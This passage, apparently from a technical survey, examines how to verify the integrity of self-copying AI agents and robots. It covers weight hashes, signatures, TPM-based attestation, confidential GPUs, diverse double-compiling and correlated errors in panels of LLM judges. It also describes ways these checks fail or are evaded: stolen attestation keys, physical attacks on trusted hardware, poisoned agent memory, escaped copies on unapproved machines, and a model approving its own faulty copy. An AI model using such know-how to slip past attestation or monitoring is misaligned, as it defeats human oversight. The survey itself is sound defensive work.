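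Accepting a near match instead would be risky. Depending on how much harmless variation a verifier allowed, scattered changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, or 54 million in a 27-billion-parameter model, could go unnoticed. A targeted change could also evade the statistical test, so Liu and Tsai recommend exact recomputation.

Even exact recomputation covers only one step in a model's history. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data, through fine-tuning and compression, to each answer the model gives.

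### Prompts and memory that change every day

Alvarez (2026), in *GenAI Security*, proposes that nothing unsigned should enter an agent's context, the text its model reads. This is practical for tools and standing instructions. But an agent's memory can change every few minutes, so no person can review and sign each version, and it is hard to see who else would sign it.

An agent that signs its own memory needs access to the private key. The signature can then reveal changes made by outsiders who lack the key, but not a bad lesson that the agent recorded itself. If the agent also copies the key when it copies itself, every descendant can sign in its name, as it could with a keyed code.

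For the parts that change less often, a delay before trusting changes can help. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how a small firm recorded hashes for all 60 skills and tools on its main agent machine. A daily check takes about six seconds and raises an alert if anything is new, changed or missing. The firm then waits 14 days before trusting a changed skill, unless someone overrides the rule with a written reason. In a test with planted changes, the check gave the right result in all ten cases, including a single added line that the firm's existing scanner had missed.

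A 14-day wait would make memory useless. A strict signature check would have rejected the helpful notes that small models left for later copies in Anthropic's replication study. An operator who exempted such notes from the check would have had no protection if any had been harmful.

### A harmful model with a valid signature

According to NVIDIA's guidance, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." A signature can be valid even if the publisher made a mistake or was dishonest, or if a faulty chip damaged the weights during training.

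CoSAI suggests that developers also sign claims about a model, such as its score on a safety test. The signature stops others from changing the score or attaching it to a different model. The score may still be wrong, but if it is, users know who signed it and can stop trusting them.

A digital signature is useful when the signer has a reputation to lose. It is much less useful against someone who signs under a new name, so a verifier has to check that the signature is valid and comes from an expected publisher.

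### The December 2026 weaknesses and post-quantum signatures

Everything above assumes that nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms, are withholding their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

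The companies added that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These standards use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to them by the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), also signed by Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others, had backed the US government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible.

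The companies haven't disclosed whether any signature method is affected. The post-quantum standards replace public-key methods, both for signatures and for the key exchanges that set up encrypted connections, so the advice to switch suggests that the problem is somewhere in those methods. Signatures and key exchanges often rely on the same mathematics, and models today are generally signed with the older methods. None of this shows that anyone has forged a signature on a model, or that hashes such as SHA-256 have failed. A user who already has a trustworthy hash can keep using it.

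Every copy of a self-copying system carries the public key. If one of these signature methods failed, anyone who could calculate the private key from the public key, including a capable enough copy, could sign altered versions that every verifier would accept.

Publishers could sign their existing models again with a new method, but each verifier would also need new code and a new public key. Normally these would arrive in an update signed with the old method. The update has to reach the copies before the old method fails, because afterwards they couldn't tell it from a forgery. Copies that are out of contact would miss it.

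Switching from Ed25519 to ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, adds very little storage. An ML-DSA signature takes 3,309 bytes at a typical security level, compared with 64 for Ed25519, and either is negligible beside 54 gigabytes of weights.

A post-quantum design can still have flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. HAWK is not a finished standard, and no production system was using it. Among the finished standards, SLH-DSA may be the most cautious choice for model signing because its security depends only on hash functions. A manifest already relies on hashes, so signing it with SLH-DSA adds almost no new mathematics that could fail. However, SLH-DSA signatures are larger, at 7,856 bytes or more.

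## Trusted hardware and remote attestation

Anyone who can rewrite a copy can also rewrite the signature checker it carries. An agent can send its weights and scaffold to a new server, but not the old server's chips. With trusted hardware, the first check on the copy can therefore come from a chip in the new server that was manufactured independently of the parent.

Trusted hardware lets other computers find out what software a machine has loaded and withhold data or access if it isn't what they expected, but it doesn't stop software from copying itself.

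### Secure boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small program built into the mainboard runs first and loads a bootloader. The bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel starts everything else. An altered stage can interfere with all the later ones, so each stage has to check the next before handing over control.

With secure boot, a boot stage refuses to run a program it doesn't recognise. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes the version that most PCs and servers use. The mainboard's built-in software, called firmware, holds an allow list and a deny list of hashes and certificates. It runs a program only if the program matches the allow list and doesn't match the deny list. The firmware checks the bootloader this way, and the bootloader is then responsible for checking the kernel.

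Secure boot has failed several times. Some manufacturers left test certificates on the machines they shipped, which let attackers bypass secure boot. The BlackLotus malware stopped enforcement partway through startup, while infected machines still showed secure boot as active. The fix was slow because many machines didn't have enough memory to add every vulnerable bootloader to their deny lists.

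Measured boot blocks nothing. Each stage hashes the next one and records the hash in a security chip before starting it. The chip keeps the record in a register that software can't write to directly. Software can only "extend" the register, using the rule

new register = H(old register, measurement)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and the measurement is the hash of the program about to run. The stage also adds the measurement to an ordinary log.

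As a toy example, suppose H multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The register starts at 0.

| Program about to run | Measurement and new register, normal start | Measurement and new register, altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 12, giving 12 | 12, giving 12 |
| Kernel | 45, giving 29 | 46, giving 30 |
| Agent software | 30, giving 33 | 30, giving 40 |

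Once the altered kernel is running, it controls the machine and can change the log entry from 46 to 45. But anyone who recalculates the register from the false log gets 33, while the chip still holds 40. The kernel also can't prevent the original entry, because the bootloader made it before the kernel started.

The kernel can still add entries. In the toy version, adding a measurement of 53 would change the register from 40 to 33, which would match the false log. A real hash function prevents this because it works in only one direction, which is why measurements can't be removed, as Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*.

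Restarting the machine clears the register, but it also restarts the sequence from the first program, so the altered kernel is recorded again.

The register's final value depends on both the log entries and their order. Operating systems often start programs in a slightly different order each time, so a healthy machine may have no single correct final value. In that case, the verifier has to confirm that the log matches the register and then judge each entry separately.

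Secure boot can stop a bad program but can't by itself prove this to anyone else. Many machines combine it with measured boot, which provides proof but doesn't stop any programs. The security chip then records the secure boot settings along with everything else it records. The NSA warns administrators not to assume that secure boot is on just because a machine has the chip.

### Security chips, enclaves and confidential GPUs

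Measured boot usually relies on a chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It has 8 to 24 registers and a private key that it uses to sign their contents. The chip generates this key itself, and nobody, including the owner, can read it out.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) keeps an agent from passing its signing key on to its descendants. The agent can use the chip to sign data but can't copy the key off it, so a descendant on another machine has to use that machine's key.

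A TPM only stores what other components send it. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay), a guide for makers of routers and similar equipment, says that the first measurement "must be assumed to be correct". The program that makes this measurement is the root of trust, and the TPM can't verify it. The guide also advises owners to protect the equipment physically, because if someone moves a TPM from a genuine device into a counterfeit, the counterfeit may become impossible to tell from the original.

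A TPM records which software started but doesn't protect that software afterwards. Processors can protect running software with a trusted execution environment, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) defines as a feature that protects a computation from the rest of the system it runs on. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares a server with others. The aim is to stop even the cloud company that owns the server from reading or changing what is inside. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

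Language models run mostly on GPUs, so protecting only the main processor would leave the weights exposed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends the protection to the GPU. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its connection to the protected virtual machine. Multiple GPUs also encrypt the links between them. A remote party receives one signed report about the virtual machine and another about the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after every check in the chain has succeeded.

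*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that the protection slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion by almost nothing.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argued in April that such GPUs couldn't yet support work spread over several of them, and so couldn't attest the training of the largest models. The Blackwell study, from August, shows that several GPUs in one system can now support such work, but a training run spread over thousands of GPUs in many servers is a much bigger job.

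### Remote attestation, with an example

In remote attestation, a device sends a remote party a signed statement of what software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles involved. One of its examples is a healthcare system that refuses to send records to a computer not known to be in a good state.

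Suppose an agent that uses the 27-billion-parameter model from earlier examples copies itself to a new server, and the copy requests patient records from a hospital's database.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Job | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The new server |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence | A checking service run by the hospital |
| Relying party | Decides what to allow | The database |
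| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's key | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good values | The agent's developer |

The exchange could go as follows:

1. The copy asks for the records, and the database asks for evidence.
2. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The server's hardware signs a statement that contains the nonce and the measurements of the firmware, operating system, scaffold and weights.
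4. The verifier checks that the chip maker has certified the signing key, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that every measurement matches its reference value.
5. The verifier signs a result. The database applies its own rules to the result and releases the records.

The nonce keeps a dishonest server from sending evidence that it saved on a day when it was running approved software.

The processor normally measures only the software that starts first, and this software hashes the 54 gigabytes of weights as it loads them. Reporting a false hash would therefore require altering the loading software, and the verifier would see that the software's own measurement was wrong.

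Different copies would get different answers:

| Copy | Evidence | Records? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy on an approved server | Valid, and all measurements match | Yes |
| Altered weights on an approved server | Valid signature, but one measurement is wrong | No |
| Altered weights with saved evidence | Wrong nonce | No |
| Exact copy on a machine without a certified key | None that the verifier will accept | No |
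| Exact copy on a stranger's server with a genuine chip | Valid, and all measurements match | Depends on the database's rules |

A copy on a machine without a certified key may still run normally. It can answer questions, browse the web and copy itself again. It can also generate its own key and sign a true statement, but the verifier has no reason to accept the statement because no chip maker has vouched for that key. The copy loses access only to services that require attestation evidence, which ordinary websites do not.

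An unauthorised copy on a rented server with a genuine chip is a harder case, because everything in its evidence is true. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about office laptops, where a company may want to allow only the machines it owns on its network, rather than every healthy laptop from a certain manufacturer. To enforce this, a verifier needs a list of particular machines or their keys, which somebody has to keep up to date.

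A developer can also use attestation to control where a model runs. In another of the RFC's examples, a manufacturer ships an encrypted model and releases the key only to devices that pass attestation. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying licensed weights to one device's hardware, so that they would be useless on any other. A copy that escaped to an unapproved machine would then be unable to run there. Neither method helps with open-weight models, which anyone can download unencrypted.

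The verifier could also be faulty or altered, so RFC 9334 allows the database to require evidence from it before accepting its results. In practice, the database's root of trust is a few public keys that its owner has stored somewhere safe.

### Systems that attest AI models and agents

Recent systems differ mainly in how much of an agent they measure. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine for its Azure cloud customers and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Including the prompt is sensible because agents with identical weights can behave very differently under different prompts. Anthropic has also published an approach to confidential inference.

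An ordinary attestation report covers the virtual machine as it started, but an administrator with access to it could run something else later. *EnclaveX* (2026) adds a component to the operating system that hashes each machine-learning application while the system is running. A separate service compares the hashes with the user's rules and gives the application its secrets only if they match. That service is the root of trust for the whole system, so it has to be somewhere the administrator can't reach.

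Some researchers attest test results as well as software. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), which applies attestation to AI agents, lists several systems that produce verifiable statements of a model's accuracy, fairness or safety scores. An attested score is better evidence than a signed one, which shows only who claimed the score. Attestation shows that a particular test program ran on particular weights and produced that score, though it doesn't show that the test was good.

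A developer could also use attestation to satisfy a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes developers proving facts about a training run without revealing the model's design, training data or weights.

In July 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden reported a weakness in the way systems that use remote attestation connect to their users. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) explains that the attestation evidence shows which software is running but not which server it is running on. A user could check a genuine server and then send data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

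Fedorkow and colleagues address a similar problem in network equipment by giving each device two keys, one to authenticate its connections and one to sign its evidence. The manufacturer's certificates for both keys contain the same serial number, so an administrator can check that the evidence comes from the device at the other end of the connection. This works well for a company that knows which router it is talking to, but someone using a cloud service usually isn't expecting a particular serial number.

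### Robots and other small devices

Many cheap controllers, such as those in sensors or robot joints, have no security chip. In 2004, Arvind Seshadri, Adrian Perrig and colleagues proposed SWATT, a way to check such controllers with software alone. The verifier sends a random challenge, and the controller calculates a checksum of its whole memory, reading it in an order that depends on the challenge. An altered controller can still produce the right answer if it works out what the original memory contained, but the extra work at every step slows it down, so the verifier also times the response.

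Suppose the calculation takes 10 seconds on a healthy controller and at least 10% longer on one that is hiding a change. The verifier could reject any answer that takes more than 10.5 seconds, and an occasional connection delay of 50 milliseconds wouldn't matter. If the calculation took only 0.1 seconds, the difference would be 10 milliseconds, and the same delay would hide it.

The timing is evidence only if the verifier knows exactly which processor the controller has and how fast it runs, nobody has found a quicker way to do the calculation, and the controller can't use a faster computer during the test.

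Researchers have disagreed about how secure software-only attestation is. In 2009, Claude Castelluccia and colleagues published attacks that let altered devices pass several such tests, and concluded that software-only attestation is very difficult to get right. Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, two of SWATT's designers, replied that the critics had made several incorrect claims. Even if the designers are right about these attacks, the dispute shows how much the tests depend on the details of one processor, a weakness that hash comparison doesn't share.

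The timing assumptions mostly fail for an agent built on a language model. The verifier may not have information about the copy's hardware, and a copy with an internet connection can probably get help from another computer. The method is better suited to a robot's controller connected by a direct cable to the machine that tests it.

A small amount of hardware removes the need for timing. SMART, a 2012 design, stores the checking program in read-only memory and adds a key that only this program can use. The rest of the controller's software can remain untrusted, because it can't alter the checking program or sign anything with the key.

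A robot may also need to act on a bad result without waiting for a person. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer in protected hardware that restarts a device into a known good state unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. The drawback is that a robot also restarts when it loses contact with the verifier, which is safe for a warehouse robot but not for a drone in flight.

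#### Checking a whole swarm

Checking a million small robots one at a time, at one second each, would take an operator more than 11 days. In 2015, N. Asokan and colleagues published SEDA, a scheme that arranges the robots in a tree. Each robot checks the ones directly below it, adds up their results and sends the totals upwards, and the operator receives a single report of how many passed. If each robot has two others below it, a million robots fit into 20 levels, so at one second per level the whole check would take about 20 seconds.

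SEDA is fast because it lets robots check other robots, which brings back some of the problems of a copied checker. Fedorkow and colleagues note that when routers verify one another, each may need its own appraisal rules and a set of trusted certificates. If all the robots receive these in the same update, a mistake in that update reaches every checker. A tampered robot near the top of SEDA's tree could also misreport the results for nearly half the swarm.

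SEDA therefore assumes that attackers can change a robot's software but not its protected hardware. A 2016 scheme called DARPA (no relation to the US research agency) weakens this assumption. It assumes that an attacker must take a robot out of operation for some minimum time to tamper with its hardware. The robots regularly exchange signals, so the others notice if one has been absent for too long. They can't tell from the absence alone whether the robot was captured or merely out of range.

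### What the evidence leaves out

Attestation shows what a machine loaded but little about what happened afterwards. Fedorkow and colleagues describe the goal as assuring an administrator that the software was authentic and unmodified "when the device started". Linux can keep measuring each new program as it starts, but Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of programs in memory to other researchers.

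Remote attestation has a serious gap for agents, which change while they run. An agent can start with the approved weights and prompt, then read a malicious web page and save a harmful instruction in its memory. A new attestation report would still show the same approved software. Measuring the memory as well wouldn't help much, because it changes constantly and nobody has a reference value to compare it with.

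Like a valid signature, perfect evidence can come from a release with a dangerous bug, so attestation doesn't replace behavioural tests.

The chip maker becomes the root of trust. It certifies the keys, and nobody who relies on the evidence can easily inspect the circuits that produce it. In 2017, researchers found that faulty code from the chip maker Infineon had for years been generating weak RSA keys in products including TPMs and national identity cards. An outsider could calculate some of the private keys from the public ones. A TPM with such a key might have measured everything correctly, but its signature no longer proved that the report came from the chip.

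Because a few companies make most of the relevant processors, a mistake by one of them can affect the evidence from a large share of the world's servers. This is also a common-cause failure, but it is less worrying than a fault in a copied checker because it doesn't depend on what the agent does or get worse with each generation.

### Physical attacks since 2025

The protection also depends on who has access to the machine. In 2025, researchers published an attack on Intel and AMD servers called Battering RAM. It needed limited physical access to the mainboard and a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a dishonest cloud company or employee could use it to compromise remote attestation and add backdoors to protected software. Intel, AMD and Arm replied that their products were not designed to resist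 physical attacks.

The Battering RAM attack worked only on servers with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail, published a few weeks later, used equipment costing under $1,000 to attack current servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. With these keys, they could also defeat the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs and run AI workloads without any protection. Intel (2025) said TEE.fail didn't change its position on physical attacks, and AMD planned no fix.

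*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack on Intel's TDX and Scalable SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The attacker needs control of the server's software, brief physical access to the machine on one occasion, and $159 worth of parts. On TDX, the attacker could make a virtual machine of their choice pass attestation as a trusted one. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), researchers had previously read data from an up-to-date TDX system, but this was the first attack of its kind to change its contents.

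Chip makers can reasonably exclude some physical attacks from their threat models, since no chip can withstand unlimited time in a well-equipped laboratory. But these products are sold as protection from the company that houses the server, and that company's technicians, who can visit the server at any time, could easily carry out an attack that takes minutes and costs little.

The Mior attack doesn't require physical access to the server. *Mior* (2026) reports that someone who controls a server's host software can read and change protected virtual machines on SEV-SNP and forge valid attestation reports. The makers' usual reply doesn't apply, because SEV-SNP is supposed to guard against a malicious host. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) also covers Skyfall, a related attack that exposes data.

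For self-copying systems, the theft of an attestation key is probably the worst of these results. The key is valuable because it stays in one chip when the system copies itself. Once someone has extracted the key, software can copy it like any other data, and evidence signed with it looks genuine regardless of what the machine is running. The maker can revoke the key, but only after learning of the theft.

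Physical attacks are much less of a concern for operators who run agents on their own servers in a locked building. Birkholz and colleagues similarly note that an owner may trust a device on its own premises but not in someone else's hands. A robot in a customer's home or on a public street has the least protection. AMD announced a tamper-resistant version of one of its AI chips in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. The chip is for devices outside data centres and doesn't protect the servers.

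### A robot that makes its own chips

Trusted hardware helps because the chips are made outside the system they check. No existing robot can manufacture its own processors. If one could, its copies would get their root of trust from it, along with their design and hardware.

Each new security chip needs a key that verifiers accept. The chip can generate the key itself, but somebody has to certify it. If the parent robot certifies it, a verifier that trusts the first robot has to accept a chain with one certificate for every generation. Any altered robot in the chain could certify a chip that signs whatever its software submits, and all that robot's descendants would appear genuine.

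Ordinary factories have a milder version of this problem. The equipment that installs attestation keys needs secret keys of its own, and somebody has to install those securely beforehand, which RFC 9334 calls "recursive problems". Manufacturers end the recursion with physical security, which can be as simple as locked doors and limited access, but a robot that manufactures its own copies has nobody else to provide that security.

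Accidental faults would also pass from one generation of chips to the next. A flaw in the parent's chip-making equipment leaves the blueprint unchanged, as with the other inherited manufacturing faults. Most flaws would produce a chip that didn't work, but the dangerous ones would produce a working chip that always reported the expected measurement.

Suppose 1 chip in 10,000 is faulty. If the chips come from outside, every robot faces that same risk, whatever its generation. If faulty chips lead to equipment that makes more faulty chips, the risk accumulates over generations, as it does for a checker copied in software, because the chip is then a copied checker too.

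If the chips came from an outside supplier, the root of trust would not be copied with the robots. Whoever controlled the supply could also stop the robots from multiplying by withholding chips, as with the salt from Earth in Ellery and Eiben's lunar proposal. But the robots would then depend on a factory they couldn't build, which removes part of the reason for making them self-copying.

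## Independent checkers and comparison between copies

A checker is independent of the thing it checks if no single fault or act is likely to disable both. Adding more checkers doesn't necessarily add independence. If three checkers each miss 1% of faults for unrelated reasons, all three will miss about one fault in a million, but a thousand identical copies of one of those checkers will all miss the same 1%.

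An outside chip supplier is one source of independence. Engineers have also looked for it in software by comparing the work of different programs, authors and models.

### Diverse double-compiling

Thompson's altered compiler put its hidden change into every later version of itself, so recompiling clean source code didn't remove it. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) shows how a second compiler can expose such a change. Henry Spencer had briefly described the idea in a 1998 message.

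In the simplest case, a compiler's published source, S, should produce its binary, A, when A compiles it. The second compiler is T.

1. Compile S with A and check that the result is identical to A. This confirms that the tester has the right source, settings and libraries. An altered compiler can pass this step too.
2. Compile S with T. The result, B, will almost certainly be a different file from A, because T translates in its own way.
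3. Compile S again, this time with B.
4. Compare the result with A, bit for bit.

If A and B are both faithful to S, they are two translations of the same compiler, so they produce the same output from the same source. If A contains a hidden change that S lacks, A will have put that change into its own binary. B came from T and doesn't have the change, so the files in step 4 will differ.

The method assumes that T can compile S correctly and that the compiler described by S always gives the same output for the same input. T must also be free of any alteration that affects these two compilations. T can be slow, or even tamper with other programs, but if it carried the same hidden change as A, the files would match and the test would wrongly pass. A tester can repeat the process with several different compilers, so that an attacker would have to alter all of them.

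A match shows only that A corresponds to S. Someone still has to check S for malicious code, though that is much easier than checking a binary.

Wheeler also explains why people shouldn't use T all the time. T may be too slow or limited for everyday work, and if people used only T, an attacker would need to alter only that compiler. With T as a separate check, an attacker has to alter two.

Wheeler tried the method on a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted version of the Lisp compiler, and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. The corrupted compiler failed the comparison and the other three passed. The work on the small C compiler also exposed an ordinary bug that made the compiler mistranslate its own source. GCC passed only after several failed attempts, each of which Wheeler and a colleague had to investigate.

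Not every user has to repeat this work. Wheeler's shorter paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, points out that outsiders can test a compiler after its release and publish the result.

The method works for the ordinary code in an agent's scaffold, including a program that hashes weights, but not for the weights themselves. Their closest equivalent to source code is the training data and training program, and repeating a large training run would cost millions of dollars and probably not produce the same bits.

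### Reproducible and bootstrappable builds

Bit-for-bit comparison works only if building a program twice gives the same file. Often it doesn't, because many build tools insert the current time, the name of a folder or a list of files in arbitrary order. Reproducible builds remove these differences, so anyone can build the program on their own machine and compare its hash with that of the official release. If someone has tampered with the official build server, the hashes won't match.

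By July 2017, developers could reproduce more than 90% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. By March 2025, they could also reproduce the live images of Debian's Bookworm release, which run without installation. FreeBSD, another operating system, has built reproducibly since October 2025.

Reproducible builds don't solve Thompson's problem on their own. If every volunteer downloads the same altered compiler, they will all reproduce the same altered program, and comparing their results won't reveal the alteration.

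Bootstrappable builds start from a binary small enough for a person to read, use it to build a slightly more capable tool from source, and continue until they have a modern compiler, so they don't rely on a ready-made one. Since 2022, the Linux distribution Guix has been able to start from a binary of 357 bytes, or 714 hexadecimal digits, which would fit on one page. The later stages can be awkward because developers have to find old compilers that can still build newer ones. For instance, GCC 4.7 is the last version that the small C compiler tcc can build.

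The root of trust is much smaller in software, but it hasn't disappeared, because those 357 bytes still have to run on a processor and an operating system that came from somewhere else.

### Programs by different authors

In 1978, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs' outputs hides any one team's mistakes. The usual reliability calculation assumed that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

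Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, then went through a million more. Six programs never failed any of the million tests, and 23 passed more than 99.9% of them.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if their failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

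About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle could be either 0 or 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so shared teaching doesn't explain them. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

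Supporters of N-version programming objected to the study, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had drawn a cautious conclusion from an experiment on one small program. They rejected the assumption of independence but did not show that voting is useless.

Independence is also very hard to demonstrate for highly reliable programs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs. If they are independent, they should fail together once in 10 billion runs. At one test per second, a tester would wait over 300 years on average to see the first joint failure.

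Wheeler argues that these results don't undermine diverse double-compiling, although it also relies on programs by different authors. Only one input matters in diverse double-compiling, the source code of the compiler under test, whereas the radar programs had a million chances to fail together. A hidden change that reproduces itself also takes clever, deliberate programming, so two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same one by accident. This is convincing for accidents, but if an attacker can reach both compilers, the tester has to rely on their having different suppliers.

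### Programs by AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the radar experiment with AI agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. To find the smallest circle containing three points, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest.

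Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But most of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The results imply that about a third of the programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and a group of three fails on those inputs whenever two of its members share the fault.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar result on 224 other programming problems. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The share fell below 30% when a single model wrote all the programs.

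### Panels of language models

Language models also make the same mistakes when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when chance would give 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

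A common formula turns such correlations into a number of effective votes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, the panel carries about as much information as

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.39, no number of judges can be worth more than about 2.6.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to models deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two answers, and in *SynthAVE* (2026), they checked product descriptions for online shops.

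| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 judges from 7 model families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 10 judges built from 5 small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three frontier models in the last row were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would produce less than one such item on average. Forecasts were even more closely related. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3.

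Researchers disagree on how much it helps to choose models from different companies. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found that it made almost no difference among frontier models. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier ones worked better, because the two groups made mostly different mistakes. This raised the vote's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, even though the weaker models averaged only 66% on their own.

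A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting gave no way to tell which one. *SynthAVE*'s panel did better than each of its members, so the outcome probably depends on whether one judge is much better than the rest.

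### Asking a model to check its own copy

Models used as judges tend to give higher scores to models that behave like them, and no other judge is more similar to a model than its exact copy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a correlation of 0.84 between the scores judges gave other models and the similarity of those models' behavior to the judge's own. The correlation remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

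Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all the answers without being told which model wrote them. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so a preference for their own names is a poor explanation.

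Some earlier evidence for self-preference was weaker than it looked, because a judge that doesn't know the answer to a question may approve a wrong answer from any author, including itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this and found that only 51% of earlier examples remained statistically significant. Models also differ in how well they judge themselves. In the mathematics tests of *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own answers than in any other model's, but this wasn't true of GPT-5.

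For integrity checking, the result matters more than the explanation. A model that treats a false claim as true will approve a copy that outputs that claim, whether or not the model has any preference for itself.

None of these experiments asked a model to inspect a damaged copy of itself, but their results on judging answers suggest which faults it would miss. If a bit flips during copying, the parent doesn't have the fault and might notice that the child's answers have become strange. If the parent already has a fault, it will probably treat the same fault in the child as normal. A damaged child that judges its own answers is the least likely to notice the damage. A hash check avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on judging answers.

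### Voting among copies

A group of copies can vote on which of them are sound. If a reliable outsider counts the votes, 2*f* + 1 copies are enough to tolerate *f* faulty ones, because the sound copies have a majority. Von Neumann's design used the same principle, but its vote counters could fail too.

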